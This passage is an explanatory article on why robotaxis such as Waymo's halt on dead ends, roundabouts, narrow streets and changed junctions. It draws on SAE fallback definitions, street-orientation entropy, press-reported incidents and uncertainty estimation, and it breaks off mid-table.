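# Why driverless cars stop in traffic on street layouts they cannot handle, and what they should do instead

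## How a driverless car drives, and what "grid" and "fallback" mean

A driverless car steers, brakes and monitors the road with nobody at the wheel. Its automated driving system is the hardware and software that do all of this driving while switched on. Robotaxis are driverless cars for hire that work in fleets within a set area. Occasionally a driverless car reaches a street that its system cannot work out, such as a dead end, a roundabout, a lane squeezed by parked vans, or a junction that road crews have just rearranged. Many respond by stopping where they are, sometimes in a lane that other traffic is using, which is called an in-lane stop. Why they stop, and what else they might do, depends on how the system drives on an ordinary street and what its designers arranged for when it cannot continue.

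Much of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE, an association of engineers, wrote it jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. The taxonomy imposes no requirements, but several of its definitions appear almost word for word in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU.

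### From sensors to steering

SAE calls the moment-to-moment work of driving the "dynamic driving task". It includes steering, speeding up and slowing down, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other people with lights or the horn. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amends the EU's 2022 rules, divides this work into two layers. Tactical functions perceive the surroundings and plan, decide and carry out manoeuvres such as overtaking. Operational functions make the small continuous changes in steering, braking and acceleration that keep the car in its lane. The 2022 text also specified that tactical functions work over seconds and operational functions over milliseconds.

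Engineers have usually built the software as a chain of four stages. Suppose a car is driving down a two-way residential street, a delivery van is stopped half in the car's lane, and a cyclist is coming the other way.

1. **Sensing.** Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the street. Perception software turns their signals into a list of objects, each with a position, a size, a speed and a label, and works out where the kerbs and the drivable surface are.
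2. **Prediction.** For each object that might move, the software estimates where it could be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. The van may stay put or pull away. The cyclist will probably keep coming.
3. **Planning.** The planner compares possible paths and speeds for the car itself. It rejects those that lead to a collision or break a rule it treats as fixed, and scores the rest for safety, progress and comfort. Here it might select a short wait, then a pass over the centre line once the cyclist has gone by.
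4. **Control.** The controller converts the selected path into steering, throttle and brake commands and corrects small deviations as the car moves.

The chain repeats many times a second. Each stage uses the previous stage's output, so an early mistake can produce a reasonable plan for the wrong situation. If the perception software labels the parked van as a vehicle queuing in traffic, the car may wait behind it for a long time.

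Some developers now train a single neural network to turn sensor data into a driving path. This "end-to-end" design has no visibly separate stages, but Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that the network must still contain the same capabilities implicitly. The four stages are therefore still a fair description of what the system has to do, even when nobody can identify which part of the network performs each one.

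Many systems also rely on a prior map, a detailed record of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals that the developer makes before the car drives there. By matching what the sensors detect against the map, the software can locate the car much more precisely than satellite positioning alone usually allows. The map also shows what the sensors cannot yet detect, such as which lane turns left beyond the next bend. EU rules require a manufacturer to describe "maps and positioning" when it applies for approval, in the same list as sensors and control units. SAE International gives the example of a motorway system that needs clear lane lines. When the lines are faded for a short stretch, the system keeps going for a while by using a digital map and following the vehicle in front. When the lines disappear again for longer, it prompts a person to take over. A map describes the street as it was on the day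 of the survey, so it does not show later changes.

The route planner picks the sequence of streets from pick-up to destination, as a satnav does. SAE classes decisions about where to go and how to get there as "strategic" and leaves them out of the dynamic driving task, although a robotaxi fleet may automate them too. This division matters in a dead end, because the route planner may send the car in, but getting it out takes a manoeuvre, perhaps a three-point turn or a long reverse. SAE's definition does not require that ability, and its notes mention only that some systems can switch between forward and reverse.

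### The operational design domain

Each robotaxi system is designed to drive only under certain conditions, which make up its operational design domain. These conditions cover the roads and areas, the weather, the time of day, the speed, and whether features such as lane markings are present. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A city robotaxi has a much broader domain, but every condition must still hold at once, so a street within its service area is outside the domain in weather the system wasn't designed for.

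The manufacturer sets the operational design domain, and SAE International notes that business reasons can shape it as well as technical ones. In practice, a large part of the domain is often a boundary on a map, which takes in every street inside it, including awkward ones and ones that changed overnight. A system may therefore be unable to handle a street even within its domain. SAE gives the example of a driverless vehicle that comes upon unannounced roadworks within its domain and cannot find a way past.

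The edge of the domain is not always sharp. Rain can start, or dirt can cover the lane lines, in the middle of a trip. SAE does not treat every such change as an exit from the domain. It leaves the system to determine when conditions have changed enough to call for a fallback, so part of the boundary depends on the software's assessment while the car is moving.

### Fallback, and who performs it

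In the broad sense, fallback is whatever the system or a person does when the trip cannot or should not go on as planned. SAE sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and levels 3 and 4 differ in who is responsible for the fallback.

At level 3, a person is the fallback. The system does all the driving within its domain, and the person need not watch the road but must be ready to respond. SAE gives the example of a system for motorway traffic jams that reaches a crash scene. The system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The person then takes the wheel and steers around the wreck.

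At level 4 the system is the fallback. It has to cope without any expectation that somebody will step in, which is why a level 4 car can run with an empty driver's seat, and why robotaxis with nobody at the wheel generally belong here. A system that can bring itself to a suitable stop only where there is a clear hard shoulder, and otherwise needs a person, is still level 3. (Level 5 would do the same as level 4 with no limited domain.)

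According to SAE International, a person who takes over may keep driving if the car still works, but a system that performs the fallback brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", and the fallback ends there. SAE defines that condition as a "stable, stopped" one that reduces the risk of a crash "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued". So a level 4 car's standard fallback is to stop. Much of what robotaxis do on confusing streets follows from this definition, or at least fits it closely.

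SAE's formal definition of fallback has two triggers, a failure that affects the driving and an exit from the operational design domain. A robotaxi that cannot make sense of a rearranged junction may meet neither condition, since all its parts can be working and the junction can be well inside the service area. SAE deals with that situation mainly through help from a person elsewhere. In remote assistance, that person gives the car information or advice, such as a path around roadworks, while the automated driving system still does all the driving. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes the car in real time.

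The minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that takes the car from normal operation to its fallback stop. SAE does not define the term, but the European Commission defines it as a manoeuvre that aims to minimise risk in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition. The legal wording leaves open whether the car must analyse its surroundings. In Brettin and colleagues' view, a car that brakes to a halt without any such analysis has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end up in a minimal risk condition.

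The stop can take very different forms. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, gives two examples. A car on a motorway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might stop immediately. SAE's range runs from stopping in the current path of travel to driving back to the depot. The inclusion of in-lane stops is still disputed, and the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published a proposal to rank the possible stopping places.

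Recent UN texts use a different name, "mitigated risk condition". Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes it as a full stop with the parking brake on and possibly the hazard lights. The guidance accompanies a draft regulation on automated driving systems that the United Nations (2026) sent to member countries on 30 July 2026. The regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

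### Putting a number on "grid"

One explanation for stops on difficult streets is that the systems learned to drive in cities with simple grids and struggle where streets are irregular. Testing this requires a measure of how grid-like a city is. *Urban Spatial Order* (Boeing, 2018) provides one for 100 cities, using street data from OpenStreetMap, a public mapping project.

Boeing's method starts with the compass bearing of every street segment. Each segment counts twice, once for each direction, so an east–west street adds one bearing of 90° and one of 270°. The bearings go into 36 bins of 10° each, with north, east, south and west at the centres of their bins so that tiny deviations do not split a street pattern in two. The entropy of the distribution is then

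H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of bearings in bin i. The more evenly the streets spread around the compass, the higher H rises. In a perfect grid, four bins hold a quarter of the bearings each, and H = −4 × ¼ × ln ¼ = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If all 36 bins hold equal shares, H = ln 36 ≈ 3.58.

Since raw entropy is hard to read, Boeing also rescales it into an "orientation-order" score, φ, which is 1 for a perfect grid and 0 for an even spread:

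φ = 1 − ((H − 1.386) / (3.584 − 1.386))²

For Phoenix, where H is 2.801, the fraction is about 0.644, its square is 0.414, and φ is 0.586. The table gives Boeing's figures for Phoenix and four other cities. The last two columns are shares of all the points where streets meet or end.

| City | Entropy H | Order φ | Dead ends | Four-way junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 2.801 | 0.586 | 18.6% | 17.1% |
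| Atlanta | 3.204 | 0.315 | 16.4% | 15.3% |
| San Francisco | 3.253 | 0.278 | 8.7% | 45.4% |
| Boston | 3.554 | 0.026 | 13.5% | 21.1% |
| London | 3.566 | 0.015 | 25.1% | 7.0% |

Phoenix is the most grid-like of the five, though well short of Chicago, which has the lowest entropy of all 100 cities at 2.083. Boston and London are close to the theoretical maximum entropy. San Francisco's entropy is slightly higher than Atlanta's, even though nearly half of San Francisco's junctions are four-way crossings. Much of the city is made up of grids that lie at different angles, most visibly on either side of Market Street, which raises the city's entropy. Boeing makes the same point about Buenos Aires, which scores only 0.15 on φ because it combines several grids at different angles. A car driving within any one of these grids still encounters junctions as square as Chicago's.

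Entropy is also a poor guide to dead ends. Phoenix has low entropy, yet nearly a fifth of its junctions and street ends are dead ends, a larger share than Boston's and more than twice San Francisco's. Across all 100 cities, more grid-like places tend to have fewer dead ends, but the correlation is only −0.376, so φ accounts for about 14% of the variation.

The calculation leaves out other things that matter to a driver. Boeing treats every street as two-way, which suits a study of urban form but ignores one-way restrictions. The calculation also omits street width, which Boeing lists as future work, and parked cars, which can reduce a two-way street to a single lane for most of the day. Roadworks that close one end of a street for a week change neither the street's bearing nor the city's entropy.

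## Recorded cases: dead ends, roundabouts, narrow streets and changed junctions

Boeing's scores describe cities, so testing the irregular-streets explanation also requires a record of where driverless cars have got into trouble. Press coverage often assumes a link between irregular streets and these problems. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026), for instance, called London's medieval layout a maze and asked how autonomous vehicles would cope. Nearly all the cases below involve Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and runs the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States. Most of the detail comes from local reporters, residents' videos and short company statements, which rarely explain what the software was doing.

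### Dead ends

In autumn 2021 Waymo test cars kept driving to the dead end of 15th Avenue in San Francisco's Richmond District, turning round and leaving. Crowe (2021), in *Why Waymo’s cars keep hitting same SF dead-end street*, quoted a resident who said up to 50 came on some days. A neighbour told CBS News' *Self-driving cars keep turning down a dead-end San Francisco street* that it had gone on for six to eight weeks, perhaps longer. Each car had a safety driver who could take over from the software, and it isn't clear whether the driver or the software made the turns. One resident said the drivers had told her that the car was programmed and they were just doing their job.

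Waymo denied that its software was confused or that its map was wrong. It blamed Slow Streets, a pandemic-era programme that used signs and barriers to keep through traffic off certain residential streets. Cars heading north on 15th Avenue met a Slow Street at Lake Street, so they had to make a U-turn, as a human driver would. That explains why the cars turned around but not why they were in the area, and Crowe got no answer on that. The cars were making detours, and although a local television crew filmed two Waymos trying to turn at the same time, neither report describes a car stuck there for any length of time.

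The Atlanta case of May 2026 began in a similar way, with empty Waymos driving into Battleview Drive, a cul-de-sac in the north-west of the city, circling the end and driving out. Residents told WSB-TV that the first cars had appeared about two months earlier and the large groups only in the last couple of weeks. One neighbour counted 50 cars between six and seven in the morning. Then a resident put a plastic child-safety sign in the road, which kept the cars out of the turning circle, and eight of them got stuck trying to turn round. BGR's *Driverless Waymo Taxis Are Bugging Out In Atlanta* puts the number stuck at a dozen or more. Neither outlet reports how long the blockage lasted.

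The residents described driverless cars, although the only Waymo that WSB-TV's crew saw had someone in the driver's seat. In FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street*, Waymo said that it had worked with its fleet partner to address "this routing behavior". It also said that its cars wait in busy areas so that they can respond quickly to demand, but it did not explain why so many had ended up on Battleview Drive. Before the sign appeared, the cars had driven round the cul-de-sac dozens of times in a single morning without reported difficulty.

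In London, a Waymo car had trouble leaving Elder Street, a narrow, cobbled street on the edge of Shoreditch and Spitalfields where a metal gate blocks through traffic. A resident filmed the car at 4.15 in the morning in May 2026. LBC's *Waymo self-driving car wakes London street at 4am* (2026) describes it mounting the kerb as it tried to reverse the whole length of the street. Residents said the same thing happened three times within a week. LBC's *Residents frustrated by 'disturbing' alarm as driver-less car wakes street at 4am* (2026) adds that the car sounded a loud alarm and that the noise had disturbed residents at various hours, including three in the morning. Neither report states how long any one car took to get out.

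In Highways News' *Trial and error* (2026), Waymo said it wanted to validate its technology on roads across the city and had limited its cars' access to the street. But the visits continued, and by June they had been going on for more than a month, according to Highways News' *Spitalfields residents being regularly woken by 'lost' Waymo vehicles*. Waymo said it had blocked Elder Street, but the cars had entered by a connecting road that was also a dead end and had needed multipoint turns to get out. It blocked more roads in the area.

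Safety drivers were aboard in London too, so the software may not have been driving. Waymo (2026) announced on 14 April that its system was starting to drive itself there with trained specialists behind the wheel, but Highways News wrote in May that safety drivers were operating the cars to map the streets. Waymo's published replies do not show whether the software was driving on any particular visit. Press descriptions do not reliably show who was driving either. When a Waymo car went through a police cordon in Harlesden that April, LBC called it fully autonomous, but Waymo said a person had been driving it in manual mode.

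### The roundabout, and a locked gate

The evidence for the best-known roundabout case is a few seconds of video. On 11 December 2024 a user posted a clip on X of a Waymo going round a small roundabout, and wrote in the caption that the car had done 37 laps. *Waymo robotaxi gets stuck endlessly circling roundabout* (Hill, 2024) reproduces the post with its date. Reported dates differ because later articles placed the event "last week" or gave only their own publication date. The loop itself could have happened before the post. The reports do not name the place, though Newser's *Empty Waymo Robotaxi Can't Escape a Roundabout* (2024) mentions palm trees.

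The number 37 comes from the caption, and Newser points out that the clip is far too short to show that many laps. The caption was written as if by a passenger running late, and KOGO's *Self Driving Waymo Gets Stuck In A Roundabout* (2024) reported two people on board. Waymo told TechCrunch that the car was empty and that the company had already sent a software update to the fleet, but did not say what had gone wrong. Jalopnik's *Empty Waymo Robotaxi Loops Roundabout 37 Times* could not establish how the loop ended, but noted that Waymo staff cannot steer a car remotely and can only give it a new waypoint. The car did not stop at any point in the clip.

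A Waymo in Venice, California, drove into a post office car park where the exit gate was locked. It circled five times and then waited eight minutes until a person sent by Waymo took the wheel, Ettinger reported for the Daily Dot. A car park has no bearing on how grid-like a city is, but the difficulty resembles the one on Elder Street because in both cases the way ahead was shut and the car did not find its own way back.

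### Narrow streets

Franklin Hills in Los Angeles has winding streets about a century old, where parked cars often leave only one lane for both directions. In *Driverless cars don't need to be in a crash*, a letter to the *Los Angeles Times*, Haddad (2026) writes that drivers there use hand signals to agree who will back up, pull over or tuck into a private driveway. A robotaxi can't negotiate with oncoming drivers in this way. Haddad writes that everyone on the block has a story of a Waymo "stalling out" and leaving human drivers to get themselves out, often with a three-point turn and a long detour. He mentions cars frozen for minutes and blocking both directions, but gives no dates for particular stalls. The letter is one resident's account, without a reply from Waymo, but it describes a cause of stalls that street maps would not show.

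In *London is the big test for driverless cars*, Wolmar (2026) describes coming upon a test car stuck in the middle of a single-lane, one-way road, apparently because it could not determine whether a car being parked was an obstruction. Like the other test cars, it had a safety driver. Wolmar overtook it, so there must have been some room to pass. He is a long-standing sceptic of driverless cars and was judging the cause from outside the vehicle.

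### Changed or awkward junctions

The most fully documented halt happened in May 2021 in Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix. A Waymo van with a passenger and nobody at the wheel had to turn right into a multi-lane road, where cones closed the nearest lane. The passenger, Joel Johnson, filmed the 41-minute trip. ABC 17 News' *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse* and Autoblog (2021) between them give the sequence:

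1. The van stopped before the turn and did not proceed.
2. It then made the turn, but halted in the road and blocked part of a lane.
3. After four minutes it backed up slightly and blocked more of the lane. Other drivers had to cross a double yellow line to get past.
4. Workers removed a cone from its path. The van stayed where it was for a few more minutes, then drove off while a Waymo employee was telling Johnson, over the car's audio system, that help was on its way.
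5. It stopped again further on, among more cones. As Waymo's roadside worker approached on foot, it pulled away once more, though only a short distance.
6. The worker finally got in and drove Johnson to his destination, about 20 minutes late.

Waymo said that the van had detected an unusual situation and requested information from a remote specialist, but that the company's staff had given "incorrect guidance". This made it hard for the van to resume its route. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how the van would have handled the cones with correct advice, or with none. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of South Carolina, told CNN he was surprised that nobody had commanded the van to stay put so that the roadside crew could take over.

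FOX 11's *Rogue Waymo causing traffic jams in Culver City* reported that driverless Waymos had repeatedly got stuck over several days while turning right at Washington and Robertson Boulevards in Culver City, California. The traffic behind had to merge into other lanes. The report drew on interviews with residents and the station's own observations on 4 March 2026, but it doesn't give the length of each stall. Some local people blamed recent changes to the road, and others blamed the technology. FOX 11 could not establish the cause, and Waymo had not replied when the story ran. Repeated stalls at a single turn suggest that something about the place matters, but it could as easily be the signal timing or the flow of pedestrians as the shape of the junction.

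Mission Local's *Waymo stalled on Valencia Street while several vehicles drive around it* described a Waymo stopped with its lights flashing on Valencia Street in San Francisco, about a week after the city officially opened a new bike lane down the middle of the street. A 30-second video shows five cars using the bike lane to pass it. The new lane may have confused the software, but the timing is the only reason to think so.

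### The edge of the service area

On Monday 2 March 2026, a Waymo with a passenger and no driver stopped diagonally across an on-ramp to the MacArthur Causeway in Miami. The date comes from Hoodline's *Miami Rider Trapped 45 Minutes In Frozen Waymo On MacArthur Causeway* (2026). The details come almost entirely from the passenger's Reddit post, as retold in Miami New Times' *Self-Driving Waymo Traps Rider on Miami’s MacArthur Causeway*. Roadworks had closed Biscayne Boulevard, so the car took the causeway instead. According to the passenger, it braked hard when it reached the edge of its geofence, the digital boundary of the area where it may drive. After a call to Waymo's support line, it moved slowly up the ramp and braked again. It stayed there for about 45 minutes while other cars swerved round it, until a tow truck took it away.

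Waymo said the event "did not meet our standard for operational excellence" but didn't confirm the passenger's explanation. The car may not have reached the outer limit of Waymo's territory. The Miami Herald reported that the service area ran from Bal Harbour in the north to Dadeland in the south, so the trip's downtown start was well inside it. Waymo's cars used the MacArthur Causeway to reach Miami Beach but did not yet drive on highways, and the causeway becomes Interstate 395 at its mainland end. The "edge" may therefore have been a highway in the middle of the city that the car wasn't allowed to use, which it reached after its usual street had closed. If so, the ramp was physically easy to drive, and the car stopped because it had no permitted way forward.

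### Do irregular street plans cause these failures?

These cases do not show that irregular streets generally make driverless cars stop. The table sorts them by whether the car stopped in traffic, what the reports suggest went wrong, and whether the difficulty was a permanent part of the street layout.

| Case | Halted in traffic? | Likely source of trouble | Permanent street plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
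| 15th Avenue, San Francisco, 2021 | No, turned back | Route choice | No, signs and barriers |
| Battleview Drive, Atlanta, 2026 | Only after a sign went up | Route choice, then turning room | Partly |
| Elder Street, London, 2026 | Slow reversing; no long halt reported | Route choice and turning room | Yes |
| Roundabout, 2024 | No, looped | Unexplained software fault | Yes |
| Post office, Venice | No, looped and waited in a car park | Locked gate | No |
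| Franklin Hills, Los Angeles, 2026 | Yes | No way to negotiate a shared lane | Partly; parked cars |
| Single-lane road, London, 2026 | Yes | Misreading a parking car | Partly |
| Chandler, 2021 | Yes, several times | Cones and wrong advice | No |
| Culver City, 2026 | Yes, repeatedly | Unknown | Unknown |
| Causeway ramp, Miami, 2026 | Yes, about 45 minutes | Geofence after a detour | No |

The cases that look most like a car lost in an irregular street plan, such as 15th Avenue, Elder Street and the roundabout, were mostly detours, slow turns or loops. The long halts with the best evidence happened at a coned-off lane in a Phoenix suburb and on a highway ramp. Among the halts in traffic, only the two on narrow streets are clearly linked to old or irregular layouts, and the evidence for each comes from a single witness.

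Much of the trouble in the dead ends began with the choice of route, since a car can drive well down a street it had no good reason to enter. A human driver who has had to reverse out of Elder Street once will probably avoid it afterwards, but every car in a fleet can repeat the mistake until somebody changes the routing. Even then the change may be too narrow, as Waymo found when its cars came back by the connecting road.

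Room to turn around is a separate factor. On Battleview Drive, the cars coped with a cul-de-sac until the sign took away the space to turn. Elder Street had too little space from the start, and a person driving a large car would also have found it awkward to turn there. A city's entropy score doesn't reflect either problem, and dead ends are common even in grid-like Phoenix.

Misreading better describes the Chandler halt, and perhaps the car that Wolmar passed, because both places had a way through that the software did not take. The software may also have misread the roundabout, although Waymo's update could equally have fixed a routing fault. At the Miami ramp, if the passenger was right, the software read the road correctly and the car stopped because it was not allowed past a boundary. In that case, the car needed a route that avoided the ramp, or permission to drive a short way past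 the boundary, rather than more practice on crooked streets.

London provides the best argument for the claim. Waymo had announced a fleet of only 24 cars there, and within weeks of the software starting to drive, residents of one street were complaining about repeated trouble. Most of the complaints concern that street, and the cars were on test, so the record may be better than it looks for so few vehicles. Saswat Panigrahi, Waymo's chief product officer, told Koopman, in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?*, that the cars had gone there to collect data, and that in a real service few would be hailed to such a street. But Chris Lloyd, the resident who filmed the 4.15 a.m. visit, had already told LBC that somebody on the street may well order a taxi. He thought it should stop on the other side of the barrier.

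Driverless cars also stop on layouts as common as four-way stops and left-turn lanes, which counts against the claim, at least in its simple form. During a test ride in Miami in January 2026, a Waymo waited a little more than 50 seconds at a four-way stop, according to Local 10 News' *Waymo launches fully autonomous service in South Florida* (2026). The Miami Herald's *We’re on our first driverless ride in Miami* (2026) describes two reporters' ride on 25 February, when another Waymo blocked a lane for about three minutes, 30 feet short of a junction, after struggling to merge left into a turn lane. It had the same trouble again later in the trip.

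Other stops had little to do with street layout. Dozens of Waymos blocked a junction in downtown Los Angeles, apparently on their way back to a charging site, as FOX 11's *Waymo robotaxis frustrate Los Angeles residents by taking parking spaces, blocking traffic* reported. Waymo blamed its software for a traffic jam in Phoenix and said it had updated the fleet within 24 hours, according to Rose Law Group Reporter's *Waymo says software glitch caused a driverless traffic jam in Phoenix*. Robotaxis have also blocked each other in standoffs, and a power cut in San Francisco left them stopped at dark traffic lights. In San Diego in November 2026, a Waymo stopped on urban rail tracks and then reversed through a lowered barrier. The transit operator was still investigating why it had stopped, according to Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*.

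There is stronger evidence that changed roads cause trouble, whatever the street plan. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* covers a recall of 3,871 vehicles after 13 incidents in construction zones around Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May 2026. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* covers another recall, in November, over closed freeway lanes and junctions where a person directs the traffic. Freeways are among the most regular roads, and the difficulty came from a closure or an instruction that overrode the usual rules. Both recalls, though, addressed the risk that cars would drive on into places where they should not be, rather than stop. They show that temporary changes are hard for the software, but not how often those changes make it stop.

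### Viral videos and missing totals

This list depends on what people chose to film and what others then shared. A car circling repeatedly is funnier than one waiting 50 seconds at a stop sign, so it is probably more likely to be shared. The roundabout clip spread because of its caption, although nobody had confirmed the number in it. A widely watched video also doesn't necessarily show a car breaking down. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a video of a Waymo on a Californian freeway in November 2026 drew more than 3.3 million views. The car had looked for a way round a police traffic block and then gone back to waiting with everyone else. After a Waymo and a motorbike collided in London that June, O'Malley (2026) noted in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style car-centric* how many people treated one photograph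 as conclusive proof that the technology was dangerous.

The setting also affects which events get recorded. Repeated trouble is easier to notice on small residential streets. On a quiet cul-de-sac, the same residents see every car, and a reversing alarm at four in the morning will wake several of them. More people can film a stalled Waymo at a busy junction, but they drive on and may never learn that another one stalled there an hour later. This difference probably makes unusual layouts look worse than they are.

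The larger gap is the denominator. To compare two kinds of street, one would divide the number of stops on each by the number of times the cars drove through it:

stop rate = stops on that kind of street ÷ passes through that kind of street

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one month a fleet stalls 40 times in a million passes through ordinary junctions and 10 times in 10,000 passes through narrow streets. The ordinary junctions have four times as many stalls, but the rate in narrow streets is 25 times higher, at 100 stalls per 100,000 passes compared with 4. Similarly, the stalls in Miami show that a robotaxi can fail on a simple street, but robotaxis spend most of their time on such streets, so some failures there are to be expected even if irregular streets are much riskier.

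The dead-end cases allow a very rough version of this calculation. Fifty cars a day for six to eight weeks would have made 2,100 to 2,800 visits to 15th Avenue. The true number was surely lower, because 50 was the figure for the busiest days. But even several hundred turns without a reported long halt would suggest that the cars can manage a plain dead end with room to turn, at least with a safety driver aboard. This would not show whether they can manage a street as tight as Elder Street.

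Waymo's published totals are too coarse for the comparison. In its reply about Atlanta it cited more than 500,000 trips a week, and Koopman reports more than four million autonomous miles a week. At half a million trips, a stall on one trip in 10,000 would still produce 50 stalls every week, enough for regular local news reports even if the cars had no special difficulty with crooked streets. A fleet that doubles in size will also have about twice as many stalls even if its cars drive no worse. Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars by August 2026, according to *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026), and the headline of The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) mentions both fleet growth and glitches.

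Older Californian figures give a rate for disengagements, which are switches from automated to manual driving during testing, but not for stops. Autoblog cites about 30,000 miles per disengagement for Waymo between December 2019 and November 2020. A safety driver may take over without the car stopping, and a car may sit still for a minute and then carry on without a disengagement. The average also combines narrow and wide streets.

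In his letter, Haddad asked for data on every time a Waymo has frozen in the street. California may now start to collect some of it. Since summer 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has let police send the manufacturer a "notice of noncompliance". The company then has 72 hours to report the incident to the state's motor vehicle department, or 24 hours in serious cases, according to Motor1. But a stall that clears before an officer arrives will probably not lead to a notice, and the notices would still need to be compared with the number of trips on each kind of street.

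## Why an unfamiliar layout makes the software uncertain

A driverless car may stall because its prior map is wrong, because the route planner picked a street that the car cannot easily leave, or because its neural networks were trained on few junctions shaped like the one ahead. Only the last of these is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in a system's training and those it now encounters. The three problems need different repairs, but a bystander could not tell them apart. Even a complete count of stalls would show only where cars stall, not why.

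### A map that no longer matches the street

To map a new area, Waymo first has people drive its sensor-equipped cars down every street. Lidar records a 3D picture, to which the company adds speed limits, lane lines and signals (Waymo, "Driver Handbook" series, 2020). The company compares the finished map to the memory of someone who has driven the same road hundreds of times and can concentrate on whatever is moving.

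In one of Waymo's examples, another car approaches a junction from the side. The map includes that car's stop sign, so the software can predict that the car will stop. Suppose a road crew removed the sign last week. The sign faced the side street, so the Waymo's cameras may not have a view of where it stood. In that case, the software keeps predicting a stop until the other car fails to slow down.

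Other changes are easier to detect but hard to interpret. Suppose the map shows two northbound lanes, but the city has since turned one into a bike lane. The cameras detect a lane line well away from its mapped position. The car locates itself partly by matching what it senses to the map, so either the street has changed or the car has misjudged its position. If the kerbs and buildings still match, a changed street is more likely. Until the software determines which explanation is right, it has two conflicting locations for its lane.

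Waymo's cars compare live sensor data with the on-board map to look for changes. According to the company, a car that finds one can reroute itself and alert the operations centre and the rest of the fleet, but the first car to arrive gets no alert. Researchers have tried to prepare software for unmapped changes by training it on maps with deliberate errors. *Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization* (Bateman, 2024) investigated which artificial errors best imitate real ones, using changes that autonomous vehicles recorded over several years.

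The software does not always hesitate when a road has changed. Waymo issued a recall in June 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, and three more drove into one on 5 November, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*. The article doesn't say whether the map was at fault.

### A legal street with no room to turn

A route planner typically treats the road network as points joined by links. Each link has a weight, usually the expected travel time, and the planner searches for the legal path with the lowest total weight. Waymo tells its passengers that its cars plan the route from the map before the trip starts and may change it if they meet a situation difficult to navigate.

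A passenger might ask a robotaxi to go to the last house in a narrow close, where parked cars leave a gap of 3.5 metres. If the robotaxi is 4.7 metres long, it can't turn round in that gap, even with a multi-point turn. Unless it finds an empty driveway, it has to reverse all the way out, which may take three minutes. A planner that allows only ten seconds for turning at a dead end will treat the close as an ordinary stop on the route.

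In this example the map is accurate and the networks may recognise everything in the street, but the route planner gives the street too low a penalty. The car encounters the problem only at the far end, where it has the fewest options. Waymo's trouble on Elder Street in London was partly this kind of problem. The simplest fix is to raise the street's penalty or block the street from routes. A more general fix would need an estimate of the free width, which changes whenever somebody parks.

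### A shape that was rare in training

A neural network learns from examples and is most reliable on scenes that resemble them. It might misread a British mini-roundabout, for example, which may be just a white disc painted in the middle of what otherwise looks like a small crossroads. Drivers give way to traffic from the right and go round the disc. A prediction network trained on thousands of crossroads but very few mini-roundabouts might treat the disc as an ordinary road marking and forecast that an approaching car will drive straight across.

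The paint, kerbs and other cars are all familiar here, and only the combination is rare. The network will still produce a forecast, possibly with a high probability, because an ordinary network gives an output for any input. Designers therefore need some way to tell when a situation is unlike its training data.

### Noise and lack of training data

If half of all drivers go left at a fork and half go right, the best possible forecast for an approaching van is 50–50, and more recordings of the fork would not improve it. Engineers call this aleatoric uncertainty. It comes from chance or noise in the scene, including the scatter that heavy rain adds to lidar readings.

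The software is uncertain at the mini-roundabout because its training data has gaps, so more recordings would help a great deal. Engineers call this epistemic uncertainty. It can be hard to recognize from a single network's output, because a 50–50 forecast may mean either that drivers split evenly or that the network has no useful information.

The distinction matters when the software is deciding whether to wait. If the car waits a second at the fork, it will see which way the van is going. Waiting at the mini-roundabout may let the other traffic clear, but it won't make the network any better at handling mini-roundabouts. If the software treats both cases as a reason to wait, the car may sit for a long time in front of a layout that isn't going to change.

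### Measuring uncertainty by disagreement

One way to estimate the epistemic part is to train an ensemble, a group of networks that do the same job but start from different random values and train on different random samples of the data. Their answers are similar where examples are plentiful and diverge where examples are scarce, because the data there do little to constrain how each network extrapolates. At the fork, well-trained networks would all forecast 50–50, so noise alone does not make their forecasts differ.

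Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, turned this idea into a planning method. Each network k in their ensemble estimates how likely an expert driver would be to follow a candidate plan y in scene x. The measure of disagreement is the variance of the logarithms of those likelihoods:

u(y) = Varₖ [log qₖ(y | x)]

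The method can then choose the plan whose lowest score is the highest:

y* = arg maxᵧ minₖ log qₖ(y | x)

This is the worst-case rule, though the full version also rewards plans that end near the destination. The invented scores below show how it works for two plans at a mini-roundabout. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
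| Straight over the disc | −1 | −2 | −6 | −3 | −6 | 4.67 |
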